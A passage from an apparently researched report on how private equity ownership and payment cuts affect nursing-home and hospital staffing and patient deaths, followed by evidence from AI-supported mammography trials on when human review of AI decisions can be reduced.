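A simple comparison of death rates would mislead because the patients changed after a purchase. New patients were less likely to have dementia or depression, and they needed less help with daily activities. Homes have a financial reason to prefer healthier patients. Medicare covers only part of the extra cost of complex patients, and at the time it rewarded physical therapy, which suits healthier ones. If a home admits healthier patients and gives them worse care, its death rate may hardly change. Difference-in-differences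 with the usual adjustments for illness gives a rise in deaths of only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 percent.

To deal with this, the researchers used distance as an instrument, meaning something that influences which home a patient enters but is otherwise unrelated to the patient's chance of survival. Families tend to choose a nearby home. The median patient went to one 4.8 miles away, and a third went to the closest. For each patient, the researchers took the distance to the nearest home owned by a fund and subtracted the distance to the nearest home with another owner. The lower this number, the more likely the patient was to enter a fund's home.

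In the half of the sample living relatively close to a fund's home, 24 percent of patients entered one, compared with 4 percent in the other half. Patients in the two halves were almost identical in age and recorded illnesses. Suppose, to take invented death rates, that 18.4 percent of the first half died and 18.0 percent of the second. The difference of 0.4 points would come from the extra 20 percent who entered a fund's home because it was convenient. Entering such a home would then raise the risk of death by

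0.4 ÷ 0.20 = 2 percentage points.

The full calculation also compares the same homes before and after their purchase. By this estimate, going to a fund's home raised the risk of death by 1.95 percentage points, or 11 percent of the average rate. The standard error gives a plausible range of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 points. Gupta and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

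The method assumes that living closer to a fund-owned home affects survival only through the choice of home. That would be false if, for example, funds bought homes in neighborhoods where people's health was about to get worse. Nobody can test the assumption fully, but the researchers reran the calculation as if each purchase had happened three years earlier. They found almost no effect on deaths, as we would expect if the real purchases caused the increase.

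The estimate applies most directly to people who enter a home because it is close, and who may be less able than others to search for a good one. With further assumptions, the researchers estimate a similar effect of 2.3 points for the average patient. However, some patients did no worse in a fund's home, and a few may have done slightly better. The researchers therefore conclude that private equity has "nuanced effects", with harm to a subset of patients.

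Other measures also worsened, although less consistently. With the distance method, the share of patients who became less mobile rose by 3 percent and the share reporting more pain rose by about 8 percent, but there was no effect on pressure ulcers.

### Which nursing staff the homes cut

Total nursing hours per patient per day fell by only 1.2 percent after a purchase. Hours worked by nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses, who help patients move, wash and use the toilet, fell by 2.8 percent. Hours worked by registered nurses, who are better trained and better paid, rose by about 10 percent from a much lower base.

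Gupta and colleagues offer two explanations for why the homes kept their registered nurses. Registered nurses matter most for very sick patients, so managers may have been protecting quality where it counted most. Government regulators also watch registered nurses more closely, and a home needs them to qualify for Medicare payments. If the second explanation is right, the homes cut the staff whose absence was harder for inspectors to detect, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks would predict.

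The pattern of deaths fits a loss of everyday attention. Among patients with fewer serious illnesses, the risk of death rose 14 percent above its usual level, compared with 8 percent among the sickest. Patients or their families did not seem to notice a decline in care when choosing a home, since admissions to the purchased homes rose by 3.3 percent on average even though their official quality ratings fell.

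### The links from debt to deaths

After a purchase, a home's interest payments rose by about 224 percent and its rent by 77 percent. Management fees, which can go to the fund itself, also rose. Rent increases because an owner can sell the buildings, pay the proceeds to investors and leave the home paying rent on them. The investment firm Carlyle bought the nursing-home chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion in 2007, roughly three-quarters of it borrowed, and sold the chain's real estate for $6.1 billion four years later. Gupta and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* investigation that found care deteriorated after the sale. The chain could not pay its interest and rent and entered bankruptcy in 2018.

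Interest and rent take cash that a home could otherwise spend on care. Because frontline staffing fell while interest, rent and management fees rose, the researchers infer that money moved from staff to these other costs. They couldn't trace the money directly, partly because the homes' cost reports often contain incomplete or unclear labor data.

Staffing and quality ratings fell more after the purchase in homes that already had more liabilities per bed. This fits the idea that financial strain leads owners to cut, though it concerns the homes' earlier liabilities and not the loan for the purchase. But the declines were also concentrated in homes bought by funds that specialize in healthcare, which may know better where to find savings and might look for them even without debt. Purchases by older funds, which have less time left to produce a return, didn't have clearly larger effects.

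Staffing cuts explain less of the rise in deaths than the headline results suggest. Using earlier research on nursing hours and mortality, Gupta and colleagues calculate that the measured cut in frontline hours would raise the risk of death by about 0.25 percentage points, only about an eighth of the total increase of about 2 points.

Medication may explain part of the rest. In their 2021 draft *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues estimated that going to a home owned by a private equity fund raised the chance of receiving antipsychotic drugs by a third. Doctors discourage these drugs for older people because they are linked to higher mortality, and short-staffed homes may use them in place of attention. The draft attributed about a quarter of the deaths to drugs and staffing together. However, the published version replaced the draft's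 estimate of total deaths with a lower one, and the 2023 revision no longer includes the antipsychotic estimate among its main results.

Some of the harm may have come from pursuing revenue rather than cutting costs. Purchased homes lengthened very short stays, and Medicare pays in full for the first 20 days. The researchers suggest that the extra days may themselves have raised the risk of death.

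The table shows which links have been measured. "Measured" means that researchers compared purchased facilities with others over time, which leaves some uncertainty about the cause.

| Link | Hospitals | Nursing homes |
|---|---|---|
| The purchase adds debt | Known from the usual structure of the deals | Interest costs measured |
| Debt leads the owner to cut staff | Inferred | Inferred, with some support from homes that had more liabilities |
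| Staffing falls after the purchase | Measured | Measured for frontline staff; registered nurses increased |
| The staffing cut causes the harm | Inferred | Inferred; predicts about an eighth of the extra deaths |
| Harm rises after the purchase | Measured for emergency deaths, falls and line infections; no significant change in intensive-care deaths | Measured |

The beginning and end of the chain are therefore better established than the middle. Patient Safety Learning's *Hospital staffing and patient outcomes after private equity acquisition* (2025) reports the hospital study's cautious conclusion that reduced capacity "may explain" the additional deaths. A stronger test would compare purchased hospitals that cut many staff with those that cut few, to see whether deaths rose more in the first group. Even that would not be conclusive, because managers who cut many staff may also do other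 things differently.

### A payment cut without a new owner

Private equity brings debt, new managers and a plan to sell all at once, so the effect of financial pressure alone is easier to see in hospitals that lost income without changing owners. One such loss came from the US Balanced Budget Act of 1997, which cut Medicare's payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5 percent between 1998 and 2000, according to The Incidental Economist's *How Medicare's hospital payment cuts are costly*.

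Some hospitals lost much more than others. Wu and Shen's *The Long-term Impact of Medicare Payment Reductions on Patient Outcomes* grouped hospitals by the size of their loss and followed Medicare patients with heart attacks from 1995 through 2005. According to an extract from the published study on the blog Healthcare Economist, hospitals reduced their operating costs per bed as soon as the act took effect, partly by cutting staff, especially registered nurses. Death rates at hospitals with large and small losses still followed similar trends until 2000.

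Heart-attack deaths were falling generally, but from 2001 they fell less at the hospitals that had lost the most income. Wu and Shen attribute part of the difference to cuts in staffing and operating costs. Their companion study also covered heart failure, stroke, pneumonia and hip fracture. Over the long term, one-year death rates improved 0.8 to 1.4 percent more slowly at hospitals with large cuts in Medicare payments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: Reductions in Medicare Payments Slow Mortality Improvements*.

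These results suggest that cost pressure can lead to staffing cuts and worse outcomes without a private equity purchase. They support the argument's claim about financial pressure and weaken any version that attributes these effects entirely to the type of owner. They do not show that debt and lower payments have equal effects. A hospital that loses income may also delay buying equipment or close a service, and staffing explains only part of the gap in deaths.

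These hospitals saved on staff almost at once, while the difference in deaths emerged about three years later. Private equity funds typically hold a company for three to seven years, so a fund could collect most of the savings and sell before the harm was measurable. The 2025 hospital study followed patients for at most three years after each purchase and would miss much of any harm that developed this slowly.

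## The view that competition decides whether cuts do harm

A fund that cuts a nursing home's staff keeps the savings only while patients keep coming. If families can see that care has worsened and there is another home nearby, the home may lose more revenue than it saves in wages. On this view, owners with strong financial incentives spend on whatever attracts customers and cut where customers can't see the effects or can't go elsewhere, so whether they are good or bad for customers generally depends on the market.

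This view could explain why private equity seems to help customers in some industries and hurt them in others. *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* (Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, 2026) cites earlier research finding that private equity improved restaurants, where diners have many choices and can judge a meal, but harmed students in higher education, where quality is hard to judge and changing college is costly. Because restaurants and colleges differ in many other ways, the paper tests the idea within a single industry, US nursing homes. Medicare and Medicaid paid for about 80 percent of patient-days in the data at rates the government sets, so homes compete mainly on quality.

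Many managers respond weakly to competition. They may keep staffing at the level that seems clinically right even where cutting it would raise profits, or overlook rivals and hire too few nurses where more would attract patients. Gandhi and colleagues expected funds to respond more strongly in both directions because debt and profit-sharing give them more incentive to, they may be better at measuring competition, and a new owner has fewer old habits and contracts to protect.

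### Nursing homes with many and few rivals

The researchers measured competition separately for each home because families tend to choose one nearby. They used the standard index of market concentration, which adds up the squares of the sellers' market shares. Five equal homes score 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, and a home with no rivals scores 1. The researchers calculated the index for the homes within ten kilometers of each neighborhood, averaged it over the neighborhoods each home serves, and divided the homes into three groups by this average.

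The sample has 1,001 homes that funds bought in 58 deals. The researchers matched each one with up to five for-profit homes that no fund had owned and that had similar nursing hours and competition, 4,461 in all. They left out homes close to the federal staffing minimum, which could not legally cut much. They then used a difference-in-differences calculation to compare the four years before each purchase with the four years after. To add up the hours of different kinds of nurse, they valued each hour at the average US wage in 2019, which was $37.24 for registered nurses, $23.32 for licensed practical nurses and $14.77 for nursing assistants.

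| Effect of a purchase, per patient-day | Most competitive markets | Middle group | Least competitive markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | +$2.90 | +$1.25 | +$0.94 |
| Licensed practical nurses | −$0.23 | −$0.81 | −$0.57 |
| Nursing assistants | −$0.59 | −$0.85 | −$0.41 |
| All nursing staff | +$2.08 | −$0.40 | −$0.04 |
| Registered nurses' share of hours, relative to its average | +20.4% | +11.6% | +8.2% |

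For a home with 105 patients, $2.08 per patient-day comes to about $80,000 a year, enough to employ 1.1 full-time registered nurses. In the least competitive markets, cuts to the other nursing staff cancelled out the added spending on registered nurses.

The totals are imprecise, with standard errors that give plausible ranges of roughly $0.20 to $4.00 in the most competitive markets and −$1.70 to $1.60 in the least competitive. Because the ranges overlap, the totals alone are moderate evidence that competition matters. They also show no clear cut in overall spending where competition was weak, at least across all years combined.

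### Comparing homes within one purchase

The same pattern could come from how funds choose which homes to buy. In competitive markets, they may have looked for homes that were about to hire more registered nurses anyway, and bought a different sort of home elsewhere.

Most of the purchased homes, however, came as part of a chain. Suppose a fund buys a chain with 40 homes in cities full of rivals and 40 in towns with hardly any. If staffing then rises in the city homes but not in the town homes, each measured against its own matched homes, the fund's choice of chain probably doesn't explain the difference, because the fund bought both groups together. Gandhi and colleagues made this comparison within each of the largest purchases and averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The effect on staffing spending was noticeably more favorable in highly competitive markets.

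Selection could explain this only if funds had chosen chains whose city and town homes were already about to diverge. Cities also differ from towns in more than the number of nursing homes, but the pattern persisted when the researchers accounted for local demographics and when they compared only markets of similar size.

The comparison is also evidence that debt alone does not explain the staffing cuts. Homes bought in the same deal have the same owner and planned sale, and normally the same financing, yet their staffing changed differently. Debt may still help explain why funds respond so strongly to competition.

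### What homes did when the government gave them stars

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, began publishing details about each nursing home in 1998, but families made little use of them. In December 2008, CMS condensed the details into ratings of one to five stars. According to research that Gandhi and colleagues cite, one-star homes then typically lost 8 percent of their market share, while five-star homes gained more than 6 percent. Because the ratings made quality easier to see from a known date, they allow a second test.

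The formula for the staffing stars gave managers odd incentives. It combined a rating for registered nurses with a rating for total nursing hours, so an hour from a registered nurse counted in both. An hour from a licensed practical nurse counted no more than one from an assistant, although it cost about 60 percent more. The website showed families the registered-nurse rating and the combined staffing rating, but not the rating for total hours.

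Homes that funds had bought responded more to these incentives than the matched homes. After the ratings began, they raised spending on registered nurses by a further 17.2 percent of the average and cut spending on licensed practical nurses by 5.2 percent. At the wages the researchers used, each patient got about three and a half more minutes a day of a registered nurse's time and two and a half fewer minutes of a licensed practical nurse's. Total staffing spending rose by 1.9 percent. The homes gained 0.14 stars for registered nurses and lost 0.21 on the unpublished rating for total hours, while their combined staffing rating hardly changed. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that managers may have been exploiting families' inattention to the unpublished rating.

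Other funds may also have avoided cuts to stay out of the news, because Carlyle's purchase of ManorCare in 2007 had led to protests and congressional inquiries. The researchers therefore estimated the change starting in 2007 separately from the change starting in 2009. At ManorCare's homes, spending on both registered nurses and licensed practical nurses rose after the purchase. Once the ratings began, spending on registered nurses rose faster and spending on licensed practical nurses started to fall.

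Owners had the least reason to compete in the least competitive markets before 2007, where a purchase reduced staffing spending by 5.5 percent of the average, or about $130,000 a year at a typical home. They had the most reason to compete in the most competitive markets from 2009, where a purchase raised staffing spending by 4.8 percent, or about $114,000. Both estimates differ clearly from zero.

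In the least competitive markets, the estimated effect after 2009 was also positive, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. So public attention and ratings may have restrained owners even where families had few alternatives.

### Homes that reported more staff than they paid

Nearly all of these staffing figures came from the homes themselves. RTI International's *Nursing home staffing* explains that homes used to report their staffing for the two weeks before the annual inspection. The homes knew roughly when the inspectors would come, so they could bring in extra staff for those weeks.

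Payroll records later showed that many nursing homes had overstated their staffing. CMS began collecting daily payroll data in 2016 and has used it in the star ratings since April 2018, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). Staffing was lower than reported at seven homes in ten, and 12 percent lower on average, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care. Researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt examined payroll records from 15,399 homes and found the widest gap at for-profit homes, according to *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, also in McKnight's.

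The figures for registered nurses, whom the formula counted twice, were especially problematic. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, compared the published staffing levels with the homes' Medicare cost reports. It found that more than 80 percent of homes might have overstated their registered nurses, and that a quarter had published at least double the level in the cost reports, according to McKnight's. Some of the gap between reports and payroll may come from honest reporting, since a home that hired extra nurses for two weeks would have reported them correctly, even though its patients had fewer nurses for the other fifty weeks.

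The payroll data also showed weekend shortages that a family visiting on a weekday would not notice. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that staffing was about 17 percent lower at weekends, and registered-nurse staffing was 38 percent lower.

Better data did not immediately change many of the ratings families saw. KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked* reports that in July 2018, CMS gave its lowest staffing rating to 1,387 of 15,616 homes, which had too many days without a registered nurse or could not document their staffing. It also found that many homes kept their rating even though their payroll showed fewer staff than they had reported, because CMS awarded stars by comparing homes with one another. CMS now rates staff turnover as well, but *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (2026) finds that its measure misses a growing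 number of short-term workers.

Exaggeration matters for Gandhi and colleagues' comparison only if it differed between the groups. If every home overstated its staff by 12 percent, the comparison would still give the right direction. They assume that any extra exaggeration by homes owned by funds was unrelated to competition, but their own argument gives some reason to doubt this. If funds respond more strongly to whatever wins customers, they may also try harder to look good during the two weeks that count, especially in competitive markets and after the star ratings appeared.

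Health inspections provide a partial check because outsiders carry them out. The effect of a purchase on inspection results was worse in the least competitive markets than in the most competitive, by 8.4 percent of the average score. This supports the view that actual care differed too. The changes in inspection results and rehospitalizations after the ratings began were too imprecise to support firm conclusions. Homes that funds had bought improved on the rated health measures for long-stay patients, but the homes' own nurses fill in some of those assessments.

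Gupta and colleagues found that deaths, which are much harder to misreport, rose on average in homes that funds bought. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure deaths. Both teams found more registered nurses and fewer hours from other nursing staff. The average rise in deaths is consistent with little or no harm in competitive markets and more elsewhere, but staffing figures can't establish that.

### Hospitals eight years after a purchase

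The evidence most favorable to private equity comes from hospitals. Gao and colleagues identified 419 hospitals bought between 2001 and 2018 by private equity funds or by hospital companies that the funds owned. They matched purchased hospitals with similar ones in the same part of the country and followed them for up to eight years.

Hospital employment fell by about 6 percent in the first years after a private equity purchase and stayed down. The number of "core" medical workers (doctors, nurses and pharmacists) fell by about 16 percent but was back near its old level from the fifth year on. Administrative staff fell by 17 percent and later by 20 percent. Deaths and readmissions did not clearly rise among patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. In the 2025 *Journal of Financial Economics* version, Gao and colleagues conclude that funds made hospitals more efficient "without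 compromising healthcare quality". In *When private equity buys hospitals*, Sevilir (2025) adds that blanket restrictions on such purchases may be misguided.

The staffing figures support this conclusion less than they seem to. The average hospital in the matched sample had 866 employees, of whom 67 were core workers and 82 were administrative. The core group includes doctors, nursing administrators, pharmacy staff and contract workers who treat patients, but the list of job categories doesn't include the hospital's own ward nurses. A lasting cut of 6 percent of all staff is about 52 jobs, while a 20 percent cut in administrative staff is about 16. If core staffing recovered, roughly two-thirds of the lost jobs must have come from the other employees, who include cleaners, cafeteria staff and apparently most ward nurses. This calculation is rough because it applies estimated percentages to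 averages, but it shows that bedside staffing may never have recovered.

Patient surveys add to the doubt. Satisfaction fell on every question the researchers examined, including how often patients got help as soon as they wanted it. On a three-point scale, that score fell by 0.04 in the first years and by 0.06 later, about half of the typical variation between hospitals. Gao and colleagues suggest that administrative cuts may have disrupted scheduling and meals. But the score for getting help comes from questions about the call button and help getting to the bathroom, which is mostly nursing work. Satisfaction also fell when other for-profit companies bought hospitals, so the cause may be for-profit takeovers in general, not private equity in particular.

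The death rates come from fewer than 200 observations for each condition. For heart attacks, the average death rate was about 15 percent, and one of the two main estimates has a plausible range from 0.5 percentage points fewer deaths to 1.4 points more. A 13 percent rise, like the one Kannan and colleagues found in emergency departments, would be about two points, which is outside that range. So the study is evidence against an increase of that size among heart-attack patients, but not against a smaller one.

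Funds might have picked hospitals that were about to become more efficient anyway. To address this, the researchers used changes in state rules that restrict companies from employing doctors. When a state relaxed its rule, a hospital's chance of having a private equity owner rose by about 9 percentage points, and administrative staff fell by about 9 percent on average across the state's hospitals in the sample. If the purchases alone caused that fall, each additional purchase would have had to remove more than 60 percent of a hospital's administrative staff. That is implausible, so the rule changes probably affected hospitals in other ways too, and the test is only weak support.

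In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the researchers found no support for the fear that private equity funds buy hospitals to close them. They put the chance of closure within eight years at 2 percent after a private equity purchase and 16 percent after a purchase by another for-profit buyer. These figures are based on four closures in the first group and seven in the second.

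### Why the hospital studies disagree

Kannan and colleagues found more emergency deaths, falls and infections after private equity purchases. Their studies and the one by Gao and colleagues followed different patients for different lengths of time.

| | Gao and colleagues | Kannan and colleagues, emergency study (2025) | Kannan and colleagues, adverse events (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased hospitals | 419, before matching | 49 | 51 |
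| Staffing | 6% fewer employees; core workers recovered | 11.6% fewer full-time staff | Not measured |
| Outcomes | Deaths and readmissions within 30 days, for three conditions | Deaths in emergency and intensive care | Falls, infections and other events during a stay |
| Result | No clear increase | Emergency deaths up 13%; no clear change in intensive care | Up 25% |

The two studies that measured staffing largely agree. Both used hospital cost reports, as Asser (2025) notes for the emergency study in *Higher Patient Death Rates Tied to Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions*, and both found lasting or substantial cuts. Their findings differ mainly on whether the cuts reached the people who care for patients. The emergency study measured salaries in the departments where patients died, which answers that question better than a hospital-wide count that leaves out ward nurses.

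The findings on deaths can also both be right. Gao and colleagues' death rates cover patients admitted with one of three conditions, so they would miss many people who died in the emergency department. HealthDay's *ER deaths increase after hospitals are purchased by private equity firms* (2025) reports that the patients whom purchased hospitals transferred elsewhere tended to be sicker, so sicker patients are unlikely to explain the rise in emergency department deaths.

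Competition may explain part of the difference. Gao and colleagues argue that hospitals risk losing more from cuts than nursing homes do, because hospital patients are younger, more mobile and better able to go elsewhere. That is plausible for patients planning an operation, but those arriving by ambulance have little choice of hospital. CMS also publishes hospitals' death rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, which gave hospitals a particular reason to protect those patients. If competition limits harm, the harm should be greatest among emergency patients, where the 2025 study found it. The intensive care result fits less well, because those patients also rarely choose their hospital, yet their death rate did not clearly rise.

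The type of purchase may matter too. Kim's *When Roll-up Breaks* separates the hospital companies a fund buys first from those it adds later. The first group gradually became more profitable, while the later additions cut staff without further gains in profit. Two samples with different mixes of these purchases could therefore give different averages.

The findings on infections still conflict. Kannan and colleagues found an increase, while Gao and colleagues say they found no difference in infections or complications but do not report the figures. Longer follow-up might explain the conflict if harm faded as staffing recovered, but patients' satisfaction fell further over the same years.

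### Seeing quality and being able to leave

Competition can make a deployer bear part of the harm sooner, because customers can leave long before a court awards damages. In the earlier example, the indebted owner would keep full human review only if it expected to bear at least 39 percent of the harm three years later. If customers would leave sooner, so that the owner bore its share after one year, 25 percent would be enough.

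For this to happen, customers must be able to judge quality and must have somewhere else to go. A daughter who sees that her father's nursing home is short of staff can do little if the next home is an hour away. If five homes are nearby but she can't tell which is best, she may choose the closest. The person who suffers from an error must also have some influence over the choice of provider. A policyholder whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim usually can't see how often the insurer makes such mistakes, and may have the policy only because an employer chose it.

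The information customers see must also be a good guide to the quality they get. Families could see the rating for registered nurses but not the one for total hours, and owners improved the first while the second fell.

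## The view that removing human review is often the right decision

A nursing assistant who helps a patient to the bathroom prevents falls whatever software the home uses, while a person who checks an accurate system may prevent very little harm and causes some whenever they overrule a correct decision. Checking also causes delay and uses time and money that might prevent more harm elsewhere. On this view, an organization should measure how much its reviewers add and stop paying for review that adds too little.

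Suppose that wrongly changing a correct decision does as much harm as missing an error. Reviewers then improve the decisions only if

p·d > (1 − p)·f,

where p and d are the error rate and catch rate from the earlier model, and f is the share of correct decisions that the reviewers wrongly change. With that model's numbers, f must be below about 1 percent. If better software cuts the error rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the limit falls to 0.1 percent. Reviewers who helped with the old software can therefore do net harm with the new one, even if they work just as carefully as before.

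Breast-cancer screening is a good test of this argument because researchers have counted both missed cancers and false alarms, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that every reader missed.

### Two radiologists for every mammogram

In some European screening programs, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a third reader or a joint discussion settles disagreements. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that double reading effectively doubles the labor in a task where the vast majority of results are negative. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, and fewer than 1 percent of the mammograms show signs of cancer, according to Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. With two readers each, that comes to about 4.2 million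 readings a year.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could take over most of the second readings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software assessed each mammogram, sent it to one or two radiologists, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

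About 90 percent of the mammograms in the AI group each went to one radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If the other 10 percent still get two readings, the average falls from 2 readings per mammogram to 1.1. That is a 45 percent reduction, close to the measured 44 percent.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
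| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 and 5.1 cancers per 1,000, a difference that could still have been due to chance.

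Interval cancers are the more important test of whether it is safe to drop a reader. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rates in the table amount to about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so the researchers decided beforehand how much worse a result they would accept. Their limit was a 20 percent increase in interval cancers, which the data narrowly ruled out. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, reports the result as a 12 percent reduction, but the data are also compatible with no change or a small increase.

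Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 1.4 more of these per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The AI may have brought forward the diagnosis of many of the remaining extra cancers, which double reading would have found at the next round. Some may never have made the woman ill. The European panel considers earlier diagnosis the more likely explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next screening round, which should help settle the question.

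The trial shows that one radiologist with AI, plus a second for selected cases, can do at least as well as two without it. It had no group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with AI, so it doesn't show how many more cancers a second reader would have found. That comparison matters if a program can afford both AI and a second reader for every mammogram.

### Hospitals that dropped the second reader

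Capio Sankt Görans Hospital in Stockholm has gone further and replaced one of its two readers with AI in routine screening. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that the hospital's radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to clear a backlog. The hospital introduced the new system in June 2023, after a trial there. Karin Dembrower, the department's head physician, says that recalls have since fallen by 26 percent and that the overall cancer detection rate has risen by 12 percent. The radiologists no longer work out of hours and can concentrate more on women with a diagnosis.

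These are the hospital's own figures, with no comparison group and no count of interval cancers. The reported 13 percent fall in false positives is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. In the hospital's earlier trial, double reading led to 1,629 recalls and found 250 cancers, so most recalls were false positives. From that baseline, a 26 percent fall in recalls and a 12 percent rise in detected cancers would reduce false positives by about a third. The hospital may be counting false positives at an earlier stage, before the readers decide whom to recall.

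Denmark's program had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent, and the reading workload fell by a third. This comparison also lacked random assignment, but its results were in the same direction as MASAI's.

The time saved is valuable because radiologists are scarce. Nicholls cites a UK census that found a 29 percent shortfall in radiology consultants while demand for imaging was growing by 8 percent. Gommers argues that AI could free radiologists for other clinical work and so shorten waiting times, according to AJMC (2026). But the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* warns that AI screening will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

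British researchers are now running a much larger trial, EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram. Zhang reports that the National Health Service (NHS) will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method.

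### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

AI does not appear to have replaced the only human reader in any routine screening program. The closest evidence is a Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026), which applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, AI labelled low-risk mammograms as normal with no radiologist involved, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

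According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI cleared 19,917 mammograms, and the AI strategy needed 22,768 readings, compared with 62,602 for standard double reading. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but it also recalled about 15 percent more women and so failed the trial's test on recalls. This amounted to about 30 more cancers and about 220 more recalls, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer. Every woman also had standard double reading, so none of them depended on the AI's decision to clear her mammogram.

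The Norwegian study *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* ran AI on mammograms that two radiologists had already read, which gives an idea of what unread mammograms might contain. The 70 percent with the lowest scores, about 712,000 mammograms, included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that the radiologists had found. They also included 625 interval cancers, but leaving the images unread would have made no difference to those cancers because the radiologists had missed them anyway.

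These figures are the strongest argument for removing the human reader even where there is only one. Two radiologists read each low-scoring mammogram, making more than 1.4 million readings in total, and found 107 cancers, or one for every 13,300 readings. If each reading takes a minute, finding one cancer takes about 220 hours, or six weeks of a radiologist's work. A radiologist might well prevent more harm by spending that time examining women with symptoms or shortening the wait for a biopsy.

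Removing human review would have delayed diagnosis for some of the 107 women. In 12 of the cases, both radiologists had scored the mammogram above 2 on a five-point scale of suspicion, so not all the findings were borderline. A health service that accepts these delays has to use the saved hours for something better. If it dismisses the radiologists instead, patients bear the harm and benefit only from what the saved money buys them.

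### A radiologist with AI compared with AI alone

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The systems tested are now several generations old, and the result averages many kinds of task. ScreenTrustCAD, the trial that preceded the change at the Stockholm hospital, made the comparison in actual screening of 55,581 women from April 2021 to June 2022.

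| Who read the mammograms | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,556 |
| AI alone | 246 | 861 |

The AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with little more than half the recalls. Adding a radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers but led to 695 more recalls, or about 46 per extra cancer. The radiologist also had to read every mammogram, or 3,700 for each extra cancer. Whether the extra detection was worth this depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against dozens of unnecessary recalls. These counts leave out interval cancers, so they don't measure how many cancers all the readers missed. The software also dates from 2021, and a better system would leave fewer errors for the radiologist to catch.

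A more recent NHS study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared Google's mammography AI with the first of two human readers on 115,973 mammograms. The AI detected 54.1 percent of cancers and the first reader 43.7 percent. Both figures are low because they count cancers found during 39 months of follow-up, including some that appeared long after the mammogram. The AI was slightly worse at clearing healthy women, with a specificity of 94.3 percent against 95.2 percent. When the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, reading time fell by 32 percent and detection rose by 17.7 percent.

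Such simulations may leave out what people do when they disagree with the machine. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, therefore asked 22 readers to settle 8,732 disputed cases from a sample of 50,000 women. After the readers settled these cases, AI as the second reader was non-inferior to two people, within a 5 percent margin. This result is more modest than the simulated one, though it doesn't rule out a gain. The readers may have overruled some of the AI's correct warnings, as supporters of removal would expect, but they may also have prevented many unnecessary recalls.

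Researchers compared seventeen ways of using AI in British cancer screening and did not recommend simply leaving people out. The best combination of saved work and early detection came from using AI twice, to replace one human reader and as an extra check, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. This fits the prediction by Li and colleagues that the cheapest way to reach high accuracy often leaves part of the task to people.

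### A software company that doubled its output

Hospitals tested AI reading before they relied on it, but a software company may let human review shrink without such a test because its developers write code faster than their colleagues can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague traditionally reads before the company merges it into the product.

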